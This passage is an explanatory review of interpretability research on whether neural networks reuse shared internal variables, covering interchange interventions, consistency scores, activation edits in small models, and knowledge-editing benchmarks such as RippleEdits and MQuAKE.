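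All four open models did poorly. On the 4-by-4 grid they scored about 40% on the one-step and two-step rules, only slightly above what a model could reach without any map. For the one-step rule, picking a random neighbour of the query word is right 33% of the time on that grid, 31% on the larger grid and a little over half the time on the lines. For the two-step rule, a neighbour is never right, but a model can rule out the twelve words used in the six examples and the query word itself. That leaves three of the sixteen words, so a guess among them is right a third of the time.

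Some models scored above 75% on the smaller grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rules themselves were not too hard. Lepori and colleagues also found that the word vectors matched the grid less closely in the example pairs than in the walk. Longer walks didn't help, and neither did showing the model complete solved versions of the task first.

These results show a lack of transfer, but they don't show that the model keeps separate copies of the map. The map may not reach the tokens where it is needed for the new task, or the model may never have used it at all. A model that mixed each word's vector with those of its recent neighbours would score well on both measures, even if no later computation used the layout. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) treats reuse of the representation as a question to test separately from success on the original task.

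Lepori and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of these models did much better on the lines, but accuracy fell sharply on the grids. Both Gemini models scored near the maximum when the prompt stated the layout. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule mapped positions to positions, raised their scores but didn't make them perfect. The researchers had no access to the models' activations. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

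### Edits that carry over between programming languages

Results for programming are more positive. A model that can write a digit-sum function in ten programming languages could have one representation of "digit sum" or a separate one for each language. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested this by estimating an edit in some languages and applying it in another.

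Each prompt described a task and ended with a suffix of formatting instructions that was the same for every task. Once the model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked it from looking back at the task description. It then had to write the program from what it had stored at the suffix. To change function f into function f* in language λ, they computed

Δ = average over λ′ ≠ λ of [ Z(f*, λ′) − Z(f, λ′) ]

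where Z(f, λ′) is the average stored state at the suffix for prompts that ask for f in language λ′. For example, they could take the difference between "digit product" and "digit sum" in Haskell, Go and the other languages, and add it to the state for a digit sum in Rust. If each language had its own copy of the function, this edit would contain the Haskell and Go copies but not the Rust one. A prompt that asks for Haskell gives the model no reason to fill in the Rust copy.

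They ran three versions of the test:

- *Transport* replaces one function with another.
- *Installation* adds a function to a prompt that names only a language.
- *Composition* adds a function and a language, estimated separately, to a prompt that names neither.

An edit succeeded if the resulting program passed six unit tests. In two Gemma 4 models, Qwen3.6-27B, and RWKV-7 (a recurrent network), edits from other languages generally recovered most of the effect of edits from the same language. Adding a third factor, the choice between a loop and recursion, made composition much harder. Pythia-6.9b, which had little training on code, showed no comparable effect.

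This is good evidence for shared variables in these models, but the tests were narrow. The four functions were all simple operations on the digits of a number. The researchers chose the two Gemma models and Qwen because they were the best of 26 models at writing programs without looking back. They also estimated the edits on prompts with the same wording as the prompts they edited, and the edits succeeded less often when the wording differed.

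A harder test varied the function, language and wording together. The edit represented a modification such as "double the result", and the researchers estimated it without using the target prompt's function, language or wording. In 160 attempts each, RWKV-7 wrote the correct program 111 times, Qwen 88 times, and the two Gemma models 71 and 48 times. Random edits and edits for the wrong modification never worked. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program contained the modification but applied it wrongly, so the modification transfers but doesn't always combine correctly with the new function.

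Other edits also transferred some of the source language's style. When Christensen and colleagues took the state for "use a loop" from Haskell alone and applied it to Java, the model wrote valid Java in a Haskell-like style, with a stream and a reduction instead of the usual loop. The representation of the strategy is therefore partly shared between languages and partly specific to each one.

Christensen and colleagues also explain why training might favour sharing. Suppose K languages use the same mechanism, which takes s dimensions to represent, and each language needs u dimensions of its own. Then

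separate copies: K(s + u) dimensions

one shared copy: s + Ku dimensions

With K = 20, s = 10 and u = 5, separate copies use 300 dimensions and a shared variable uses 110. Sharing reduces the count by (K − 1)s, so the reduction grows by s with each additional language that uses the mechanism.

Christensen and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial data with this structure, using eight "languages" and three "functions". Limited-attention models could attend to only eight positions at a time, while full-attention models could attend to the whole sequence. Both predicted the data almost equally well. Composition succeeded in 99% of trials in the limited-attention models and 9% in the full-attention models. But once the researchers hid the description, the full-attention models passed only 8% of trials even with the correct prompt. The information was not at the suffix, so the failed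 edits are not evidence of separate copies. The same edits also largely failed at the suffix of Mistral-Small-3.2, and the researchers accept that this model may store shared representations somewhere else.

### Changing one weight in a drawing

Kumar and colleagues changed weights in the pairs of image-drawing networks, including the pair that draws the Picbreeder skull, to look for fracture (one regularity stored in several pieces) and entanglement (independent things affecting each other).

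Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. The two sides of a symmetrical picture are like two queries about the same shape. Changing a weight that controls the shape should alter both sides together if the network encodes the shape once, but should often alter only one side and break the symmetry if it encodes each side separately.

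The researchers first converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. Finally, they varied one weight at a time in both networks and redrew the picture after each change.

Changes to the weights of the evolved butterfly network consistently preserved the symmetry of the wings, but in the trained copy they frequently broke it. The apple networks differed in whether features could change independently. Changing one weight in the evolved network swung the stem around the top of the apple, while changing a weight in the trained copy often altered the stem, body and colour together. The neurons' activations fit this pattern. Symmetry appears early in the evolved skull network and persists through its layers,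 but in the trained copy it appears only at the output.

The trained copies may contain shared factors, each spread over many weights. To check this, Kumar and colleagues also moved the skull networks along random directions in weight space. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still showed signs of fracture. Networks with a more conventional type of neuron also looked fractured. The researchers chose which weight changes to print, aiming to show both networks at their best while staying representative, and published the full set.

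The evidence covers three pictures, and readers mostly judge it by eye. Each network also learned only one picture, so a shared variable would have helped it far less than it would help a model trained on thousands of contexts with the same mechanism. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether a network trained on many skulls would start to represent their symmetry with a single shared variable.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the same kind of evolution with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, so a fixed target may matter more than gradient training.

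For large models, Kumar and colleagues rely mainly on behaviour and on other researchers' studies of model internals. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but always failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may have unified its methods of addition, or may just have separate methods that cover more cases.

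The follow-up *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that gradient training can produce more orderly networks. The researchers trained a second network to compress the first network's activations, and penalised the first network when the compression failed. The penalty made the activations of a butterfly-drawing network visibly more regular. With the penalty, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 could solve unseen problems after about a twelfth as many training steps. Regular activations could still contain several copies of a variable, so a transfer test would be needed to determine whether these networks share more of their variables.

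## Whether an intervention changes every answer consistently

The fan-out score counts answers one at a time, whereas a consistency test scores each intervention as a whole. An intervention passes only if every answer that depends on the edited variable changes to match the new state and all other answers stay the same. Suppose swapping France for China makes a model answer "Beijing" for the capital but still "euro" for the currency. "Beijing" adds to the fan-out score, but the swap fails the consistency test because no country fits both answers.

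To run the test, researchers need to know which answers the new state implies. They derive these from a hypothesis about what the network computes, written as a small causal model.

### Swapping one variable between two runs

*Causal abstraction* is a match between a network and a simpler causal model in which intervening on either gives corresponding results. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) introduced a procedure for testing for such a match in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Researchers write down the simple model, guess which part of the network holds each of its variables, and check the guess with *interchange interventions*. In each one, they run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then repeat the base run with one internal representation replaced by its counterpart from the source run.

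Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y at some location L and then adds z. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6), copying S from the source in the simple model gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network should also output 12 when its activations at L are copied from the source run.

A single swap proves little. A network that stored y + z at L would output 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the two hypotheses predict 12 and 15. The definition therefore covers all pairs of inputs:

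C(base, S ← source) = N(base, L ← source) for every base and source

Here C is the output of the causal model and N is the output of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to meet the same condition, so that it has a chosen causal structure.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give the general theory in *Causal Abstraction*. An *alignment* assigns each variable of the simple model its own group of variables in the network, plus a rule that translates the group's state into a value for that variable. It ignores the rest of the network. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if interventions on the groups have the same effects, after translation, as the matching interventions on the simple model.

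Single neurons rarely line up with single variables. In one of the paper's examples, two neurons encode two yes-or-no inputs rotated by 20°, so each neuron mixes both. Overwriting one neuron would disturb both inputs. The theory therefore allows a change of coordinates. In this example, an experimenter can rotate the activations back by 20°, swap one coordinate, and rotate the result forward again. Swapping a direction in the residual stream works the same way.

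On the grid, the simple model has two variables, the column x and the row y. The base is "right, up", which ends in the centre, and the source is "right, right", which ends in the bottom-right corner. Copying only the column should give column 2, distance 3, and "right" as the only illegal move. If the copied location also holds the row, the token moves to the corner, where the distance is 2 and "down" is illegal as well. The column answer is still correct, so a researcher who checked only that answer would miss the mistake. The answer for "down" reveals it, because that answer depends only on the row and should not have changed.

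Real networks rarely satisfy the equation for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on judging how two sentences are related, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The sentences contained several quantifiers and negations. The simple model was a tree that finds the relation between matching phrases, such as the two objects, and combines these relations into the final label. BERT, an early transformer, labelled 88% of the test items correctly, and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, labelled 46% correctly.

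For each phrase in the tree, the researchers took 1,000 items that the network labelled correctly and ran all million swaps between them at each candidate location. They then looked for the largest set in which every swap, in both directions, gave the label the tree predicted. For almost every phrase, they found a sizeable set in BERT and a much smaller one in the LSTM. They could detect information about the relation between the objects in nearly every location using probes, but swaps worked in only a few.

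The evidence has two weaknesses. A location that has no effect passes every swap that should leave the label unchanged, and the researchers required only that at least one swap in each set should change it. They also checked every swap against only one answer, the final label. The results are evidence that BERT uses the phrase relations for this task, but they don't show whether it uses any of them to answer several queries.

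### Scoring the answers together

With several queries, each intervention j has a set of dependent queries and a set of independent ones. Let cⱼ be 1 if all the dependent answers are right for the new value and all the independent answers are unchanged, and 0 otherwise. For m interventions,

consistency score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m

Average accuracy across the answers can't replace this score. Suppose three answers depend on the edited variable and each is right after 90% of the edits, so the average is 90%. If their errors are independent, all three are right after 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the edits. That figure rises to 90% if the errors always occur together, for example because the edit sometimes fails to change the variable, and falls to 70% if no two errors ever coincide.

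The same arithmetic applies to the swaps of countries, months, animals and number words, which succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. If the four answers for each swap had changed independently, each with that success rate, all four would have changed in about one of the 48 swaps, compared with 19 if they had always changed together.

A score above the one expected from independent answers doesn't prove the answers share a variable, because some edits may be easier than others. Suppose each edit is tested on three answers. Half the edits always change all three correctly, and after the other half, each answer has an independent 80% chance of being right. Each answer is then right 90% of the time overall, but all three are right after 75.6% of the edits instead of 72.9%. Researchers should therefore compare edits of similar difficulty. Even then, they need the cross-query transfer test, because an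 edit that reaches several separate copies can succeed or fail on all of them at once.

Researchers should also test the network with the same queries on inputs in which the variable really has the new value. The network makes mistakes on ordinary inputs too, so an edit can hardly be expected to score higher than the network does on these inputs.

### A hidden cause with two effects

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) trains a small transformer on a task where probability theory determines the right answers exactly. The training data consist of groups of three symbols. One stands for a *parent*, which is + or − with equal probability, and the other two stand for its *children*, each of which matches the parent with probability p. The three symbols appear in random order, and the transformer learns to predict the next one.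 When a child comes before the parent, the network has to reason from an effect to a cause it has not yet seen.

The data has three *contexts*, with p = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each has its own six symbols, and nothing in the data shows which symbols play the same role in different contexts. In one context per network, the researchers removed the parent from training whenever it came after both children. The network was therefore never trained to infer the parent from two children in that context, though it was in the other two. They trained 15 networks for each choice of held-out context, 45 in total. Each had two layers, a residual stream of 16 numbers, and 4,051 parameters.

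The evidence about the parent is easiest to write in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of + to the probability of −. Each + child adds λ = ln(p / (1 − p)), and each − child subtracts it. For p = 0.8, λ is ln 4, or about 1.39. With one + child, the parent has an 80% probability of being +. Two + children give 2λ, or odds of 16 to 1, which raises the probability to about 94%. One child of each kind gives 50%.

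After one child, the network has to predict both the parent and the other child, the sibling. If the child is + and p = 0.8, the sibling is + with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In general,

tanh(sibling log-odds / 2) = (2p − 1) × tanh(parent log-odds / 2)

The formula simplifies because tanh of half the log-odds equals twice the probability minus 1. If the parent's probability is 0.8, this gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Multiplying by 2p − 1, which is also 0.6, gives 0.36, so the sibling's probability is (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68.

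A heuristic ensemble could get both numbers right without any belief about the parent, by storing two rules for each child symbol, one for the parent and one for the sibling. Its ordinary predictions would also satisfy the formula, so the researchers had to intervene to distinguish it from a unified model.

They first had to find where the networks held the evidence. Only one of the two attention layers mattered in each network, and it roughly averaged the vectors of the symbols seen so far. Children with the values + and − moved this average opposite ways along a common direction. Mohammadpour and Franke call this direction the *belief coordinate*. Two agreeing children leave the average where one child would, and two disagreeing children cancel out. The coordinate therefore shows which value the evidence favors but not how much evidence there is.

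The amount comes from the network's final rescaling step. Each symbol's vector encodes both its value and its role (parent or one of the two children). The three role vectors sum to zero, so the average of any two is half as long as the third and points the opposite way. This makes the residual stream shorter after two children than after one. The rescaling step divides by the stream's overall size, so the same belief has a larger effect on the output after two children.

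For the intervention, the researchers added belief along the coordinate just after the attention layer. One unit is the belief that a single child produces. They then read the predictions for the parent and the sibling from the same output. For p = 0.8, Bayes's rule requires these pairs:

| Belief after the edit | Probability that the parent is + | Probability that the sibling is + |
|---|---|---|
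| −1 unit | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 unit | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 2 units | 0.94 | 0.76 |

Large edits test the formula more severely than small ones. If the sibling's log-odds rose in proportion to the parent's, its probability would reach 0.82 at two units. Under Bayes's rule, it reaches only 0.76 at that point and stays at or below 0.8 however high the parent's probability rises.

Across all 45 networks and three contexts, adding one unit shifted the parent's log-odds by slightly less than λ. With two children in the input, the same edit had a larger effect, by about the factor the rescaling step predicts. The sibling's prediction followed the formula across the range of edits, most closely at p = 0.9. This match is stronger evidence than two answers changing in the right direction, because the formula also specifies how much each answer must change.

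The experiment doesn't fully exclude separate copies, because the researchers found the coordinate from the geometry of the activations rather than by its effect on a single answer. A residual stream of 16 numbers leaves little room for duplicates, but a transfer test would settle whether they exist. The experiment also covered only two dependent answers, and Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results don't carry over directly to large models.

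In the held-out contexts, the parent's log-odds correctly matched λ after one child but fell short of 2λ after two agreeing children. For p = 0.8, the networks therefore gave the parent a probability below the correct 94%. The residual stream had shrunk only 67% as much as in the other contexts, which the researchers attribute to many small misalignments between the networks' components. The error on these predictions was about ten times the average over all positions, but still far below that of a random baseline.

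The networks' predictions for the new case moved in the direction the evidence supported, but not as far as the evidence warranted. Separate rules for each pair of children would not have helped there, because training never covered those pairs. Rules for single symbols, with their effects added together, could have produced a similar result, so the held-out predictions are weaker evidence for a shared belief than the intervention is.

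### An edit that changes more than its target

The test also requires independent answers to stay the same, and the edit itself can cause this part to fail. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number came close to that curve. The mean and spread of a bell curve can each change without the other.

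The researchers tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. They subtracted the average activation for lists with mean 300 from the average for lists with mean 700, and added half the difference. The mean moved to 500, but the spread became much too large.

The activations for different means lie along a curve, so the straight edit produced activations that ordinary lists don't. When Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to its original value. A researcher who tried only the straight edit might have concluded that the model can't represent the mean separately from the spread.

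### One edit and the trajectory that follows

In physical motion, many more answers depend on a single change. If a disc's velocity changes, so do all its later positions, the time of any collision, and the other disc's path afterward.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, tested whether one edit to a network's hidden state produces the whole new trajectory. They trained a recurrent network to predict two discs moving and colliding in a square arena. The network carries a hidden state of 192 numbers from one time step to the next. In half of the training examples, one component of one disc's velocity changed suddenly.

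To build the edit, they compared 1,024 pairs of runs that differed only in a change of velocity, and extracted the directions that best captured the difference in the hidden state. A linear formula used the requested change of velocity and the current positions and velocities to calculate how far to move the hidden state along each direction. They edited the hidden state once, at step 7, and let the network run for 12 more steps without new observations.

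A trial passed only if it met five conditions at once, each within a tolerance set in advance:

- The edited velocity had the requested value.
- Quantities that follow from it immediately, such as the relative velocity of the discs, were right.
- The next 12 states matched a simulation of the changed motion.
- The other seven positions and velocities were right at the moment of the edit, when they should not have changed.
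- The motion obeyed the simulator's laws, so the discs did not overlap or leave the arena.

Edits along one or two directions failed, and four was the smallest number of directions that passed. The researchers then applied the method, without further changes, to three newly trained networks. They scored trials with no contact separately from trials whose original trajectory included a contact.

| Network | Trials passed, no contact | Trials passed, contact |
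|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The researchers required at least 80% in both columns for two of the three networks, and the method met this standard. When the networks received the new velocity as an ordinary observation, at least 92.2% of trials passed in every case. Network 3 could therefore handle the changed motion, and its 71.1% is due more to a poor edit than to a poor model of the discs. Random edits of the same size didn't reach the target in any network.

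The method also worked for changes to both components of a disc's velocity, although neither the training of these networks nor the fitting of the edit had included such changes. In the median network, 90.1% of these edits passed, compared with 97.0% when the network observed the change.

Some of this consistency comes from the design of the network. One decoder reads all the positions and velocities from the same 192 numbers, and after the edit there are no observations from which the network could recover the old velocity, whereas a language model can usually still attend to its prompt. The four directions also hold only part of the network's description of the scene. Liu and Chen estimate that one step later, less than 3% of the edit's influence remained in those directions and the rest had spread through the hidden state.

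Networks passed the basic test of the trajectory after edits to a disc's position, but they also passed after a random edit or no edit, so the test did not show that the position edits worked. The edits shifted the disc by at most 0.2 units in an arena ten units wide, which may have been too little for the scoring to detect. A high consistency score is weak evidence that an edit worked unless an unedited network fails the same test.

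### When only some answers change

A partial pass means that a variable controls some answers but not others. Suppose a network uses one column variable to answer the column and legal-moves queries but has separate rules for distance. Changing the column from 1 to 2 in the centre of the grid makes the network answer that the column is 2 and "right" is illegal, but it still gives the distance as 2, which is now wrong. Two of the three answers are right every time, so the fan-out score is 2 out of 3, but the consistency score is zero because all three are never right together.

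Researchers should report which queries fail as well as how many edits pass. If the same query fails every time, the model probably doesn't use the edited variable to answer it. If different queries fail on different trials, the edit is probably imprecise.

The score also depends on the list of queries. In the experiment that swapped Spanish for French, nearly every swap would pass if the list contained only the four questions about the language, but nearly all would fail if it also included continuing the passage. Researchers should fix the list in advance, or they could drop failing queries until the network passed.

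An abstraction can also hold for only some inputs, as it did for BERT. Exact causal abstraction either holds or fails, so Geiger and colleagues add an approximate version that allows degrees. Researchers can measure the degree by the share of interchange interventions that succeed, but quite different networks can have the same share. With five equally common queries, one network might use the variable for four and answer the fifth by a separate rule, while another uses the variable for all five but on only four-fifths of the inputs. Both score 80% if each swap is tested on a single query. If a swap counts as a success only when all five answers match the prediction, the first network scores zero and the second still scores 80%.

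Finally, a query may use the variable but have a second source for the answer. After the edit, a language model can recompute the old value from the prompt, which leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers can check for this by blocking attention to the earlier tokens and repeating the edit. If the answer now changes to fit the new value, the query does use the variable, and the first edit failed to change the answer because of the second source.

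## Whether a changed fact spreads to its consequences

An edit to a network's activations lasts for one run, but a change to its weights alters every later run, so researchers can then ask the model any question that the change should affect. Suppose someone edits a language model so that it gives a singer's country as Japan instead of France. It should then give Tokyo as the capital of her country and Japanese as its main language, while her date of birth stays the same. A model that stores her country once and works out the capital and language from it should pass this test, while a heuristic ensemble with separate rules for "her country" and "the capital of her country" should fail.

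### How researchers edit a fact

*Knowledge editing* treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (singer, country, France), and replaces the object. Most studies use one of three methods. ROME changes the weights of one block of neurons. MEMIT changes blocks in several layers and can insert many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to calculate the weight changes.

ROME and MEMIT treat a block of neurons as a memory that turns a *key*, a vector for the subject, into a *value*, a vector that leads to the answer. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) gives the quantity that such methods minimise:

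‖WK₁ − V₁‖² + ‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

W is the new weight matrix. K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and K₀ and V₀ hold those of facts that should not change. The paper objects that this formulation treats facts as isolated pairs. The goal of the edit is to make the model complete a sentence such as "The singer's country is" with the new answer. The formula doesn't require the change to pass through a representation that the model also uses to answer other questions.

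### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Two benchmarks from 2023 established that edits spread poorly. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, used the term *ripple effects* for the further changes that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 2,000 edits that add recent facts and 2,000 that insert false ones, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The questions fall into six groups. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

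| Group | What the test checks after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, the same man, has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
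| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that changed the direct answer, and only questions about facts the model had got right before the edit. Even so, the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and MEND had average accuracies between 38% and 66% on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Accuracy was lowest for well-known subjects, which have more related facts. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

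The researchers also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. For popular subjects, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on logical generalisation was 57.2% with this prompt, compared with 22.0% with ROME. The model could work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so ROME's failures can't all be due to a general inability to combine facts. On relation specificity, which tests facts that the edit should leave unchanged, LLaMA scored 78.0% with the prompt and 20.6% with ROME, so ROME had damaged many of these facts. The comparison is rough because the two methods succeeded on different sets of edits.

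*PropMEND* (2025) found that 31.9% of the questions about consequences in its RippleEdits test set have answers that appear word for word in the edit. A model could get these right without reasoning, by repeating the new object whenever the subject comes up. This may partly explain why accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting.

If a model kept separate, intact copies of a fact and the edit changed only one, it should give the old answer to questions that rely on the others. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits, and the models gave the old answer in 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, they declined to answer or produced something wrong or unrelated. These percentages probably understate how often old answers survived, because the old answer is correct in the relation specificity tests and so can't count as a failure there.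 Still, many of the failures look more like damage from the edit than like answers from untouched copies.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested longer chains of facts. In one example, they changed the creator of *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and moved the headquarters of the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. They then asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The answer should change from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing.

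Their main dataset has 9,218 such cases with two to four steps, and they ran their experiments on 3,000 of them. They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every original fact separately. They counted a case as correct if the model correctly answered any one of three wordings of the question. The last column below shows results for prompts that encouraged GPT-J to write out its reasoning.

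| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions correct | Correct with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fair baseline is 40.5%, not 100%, because GPT-J often failed to combine facts it could recall individually. On a second dataset of real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as new heads of government, MEMIT inserted every fact, but accuracy on chain questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%.

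Zhong and colleagues also built MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an external list and has the model split each question into steps and check each step against the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9% of the main dataset's questions. The method is useful in practice, but its results provide little evidence about the model's internal representations, because the new facts never enter the weights.

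*DeepEdit* (2024) later found that 998 of the 3,000 reference answers were wrong when all the edits were applied at once, because an edit for one question could change the answer to another. Zhong and colleagues have since corrected the subset. The figures above come from experiments that edited the facts for one case at a time, so these conflicts do not affect them.

### The old fact often remains

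Changing a fact with a small weight edit still often fails to change what follows from it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes recent methods that reliably change the direct answer but often fail when a question needs another reasoning step. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran part of RippleEdits on two models that generate text by filling in masked words. One model scored 33% on logical generalisation and the other 50%, but on samples of only nine and eight edits. Unwanted changes also remain common and can affect facts far from the edited one. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) assembled 11,427 facts from many domains to study and predict which ones an edit will disturb.

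*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) suggested that an edit may add a signal without changing what the model has stored. In one example, after an edit changed an answer to "China", the model also answered "China" to questions that needed a further step, although it had answered them correctly before the edit.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found stronger evidence for this. They edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, then trained a *mask*, which sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, to make the original answer more likely than the new one. They used one mask for thousands of different edits to each model, then tested it on edits it had not been trained on.

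The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. On the unseen edits, the original answer became more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most 7.2% before masking. A mask could hardly have stored the old answers to facts outside its training set, so the model must still have contained them. The edits seem to add a strong signal that later attention heads pick up and that overrides the old fact.

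Holmov and colleagues think this explains why edits don't spread. The explanation is plausible, but their main experiments measured only the edited facts, not their consequences. They also found that the damage varies between models. ROME raised GPT-2 XL's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, but LLaMA-3.2's only from 9.46 to 9.59.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) compared ways of inserting a fact by testing whether the model used it in related contexts, kept to it when challenged, and represented it like facts learned normally. Targeted weight edits did poorly, but fine-tuning (further training) on many machine-written documents consistent with the fact often succeeded, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

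Success of this kind is harder to interpret because the documents may state some of the consequences outright. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* also reports large improvements, but its method trains the model on multi-step examples built from the edited fact, which a heuristic ensemble could learn as extra rules. The test is informative only for consequences that did not appear in training, such as Slocum and colleagues' rough numerical estimates, which are several steps away from the inserted fact.

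### Working out a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) kept all the consequences out of training. They gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on their distances and directions from known cities. One example gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. Almost all the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not identify a city from a close neighbour, and the distances contained random errors. They told the model in its instructions that each code stood for a real city, but no example named the city or mentioned its country or food.

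The fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time when asked what the code stood for. They put an average probability of 57% on the right local food among five choices, compared with 20% for guessing, even though the wrong choices came from neighbouring countries. A model without the fine-tuning did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 training examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably inferred the city during training, rather than recalling distances and calculating the location when asked.

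As in the cross-query transfer test, training on one kind of question, here distance and direction, also changed the answers to another, here food. Learning a separate rule for each distance would not explain why the model favored French food for City 50337. The result is good evidence that the code name became linked to something the model already used to answer many questions about Paris. However, an average of 56% doesn't show whether the same models got the city, country and food right.

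Other hidden facts gave mixed results:

- After training on inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as x + 14, the models could often write the function's definition and run it backwards. When they had to compose two functions, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.
- When the training data mixed two functions without naming either, the models identified the pair more often than the baseline but still did poorly.
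- When the hidden city was Ankara, the models took it for Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data.
- The models gave less accurate distances to cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one, perhaps because they had rarely had to produce such small numbers in training.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, a newer open model. Fine-tuning every layer almost completely failed to produce the new answers, perhaps because the model overfitted the training examples. Fine-tuning a single layer worked well for functions and to some extent for cities. The main effect of this single-layer fine-tuning was to add one fixed direction to the activations. The researchers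 got similar results when they trained such a direction from scratch and added it only at the code name.

They suggest that the model already has a representation of the hidden city or function, which many later computations use, and that the added direction moves the code name towards that representation. This would be a clear case of fan-out. But the learned direction had little in common with the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name, and repeated training runs produced quite different directions. Several directions may lead to the same representation in later layers, but the experiments don't establish this.

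A model can also infer things that don't follow from a new fact. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in five language models that the mechanism behind correct inferences from new facts also produces false ones when two things merely occur together in training. Suppose everyone in the training data who lives in France also happens to play chess. A model might then say that a new resident of France speaks French and plays chess. Researchers therefore also need to test questions whose answers should not change, just as they do when they edit activations.

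### When poor spread counts against a unified model

Like an activation edit, a weight edit can change one output directly and bypass the shared variable, which leaves a unified model intact. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a unified model passes the test if the edit reaches its shared representation and fails otherwise, and that a heuristic ensemble always fails. Let r be the probability that the edit reaches the representation in a unified model. Then

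(probability of failure in an ensemble) / (probability of failure in a unified model) = 1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.1, the ratio is about 1.1, so a failure is almost no evidence either way. With r = 0.9, the ratio is 10.

For ROME and MEMIT, r is probably low. The old answer often comes back when a mask removes part of the edited layer, and ROME can damage facts that should not have changed. A failure would be more informative if researchers ruled out both problems first. They should also confirm that the model gives the right consequences when the prompt states the new fact.

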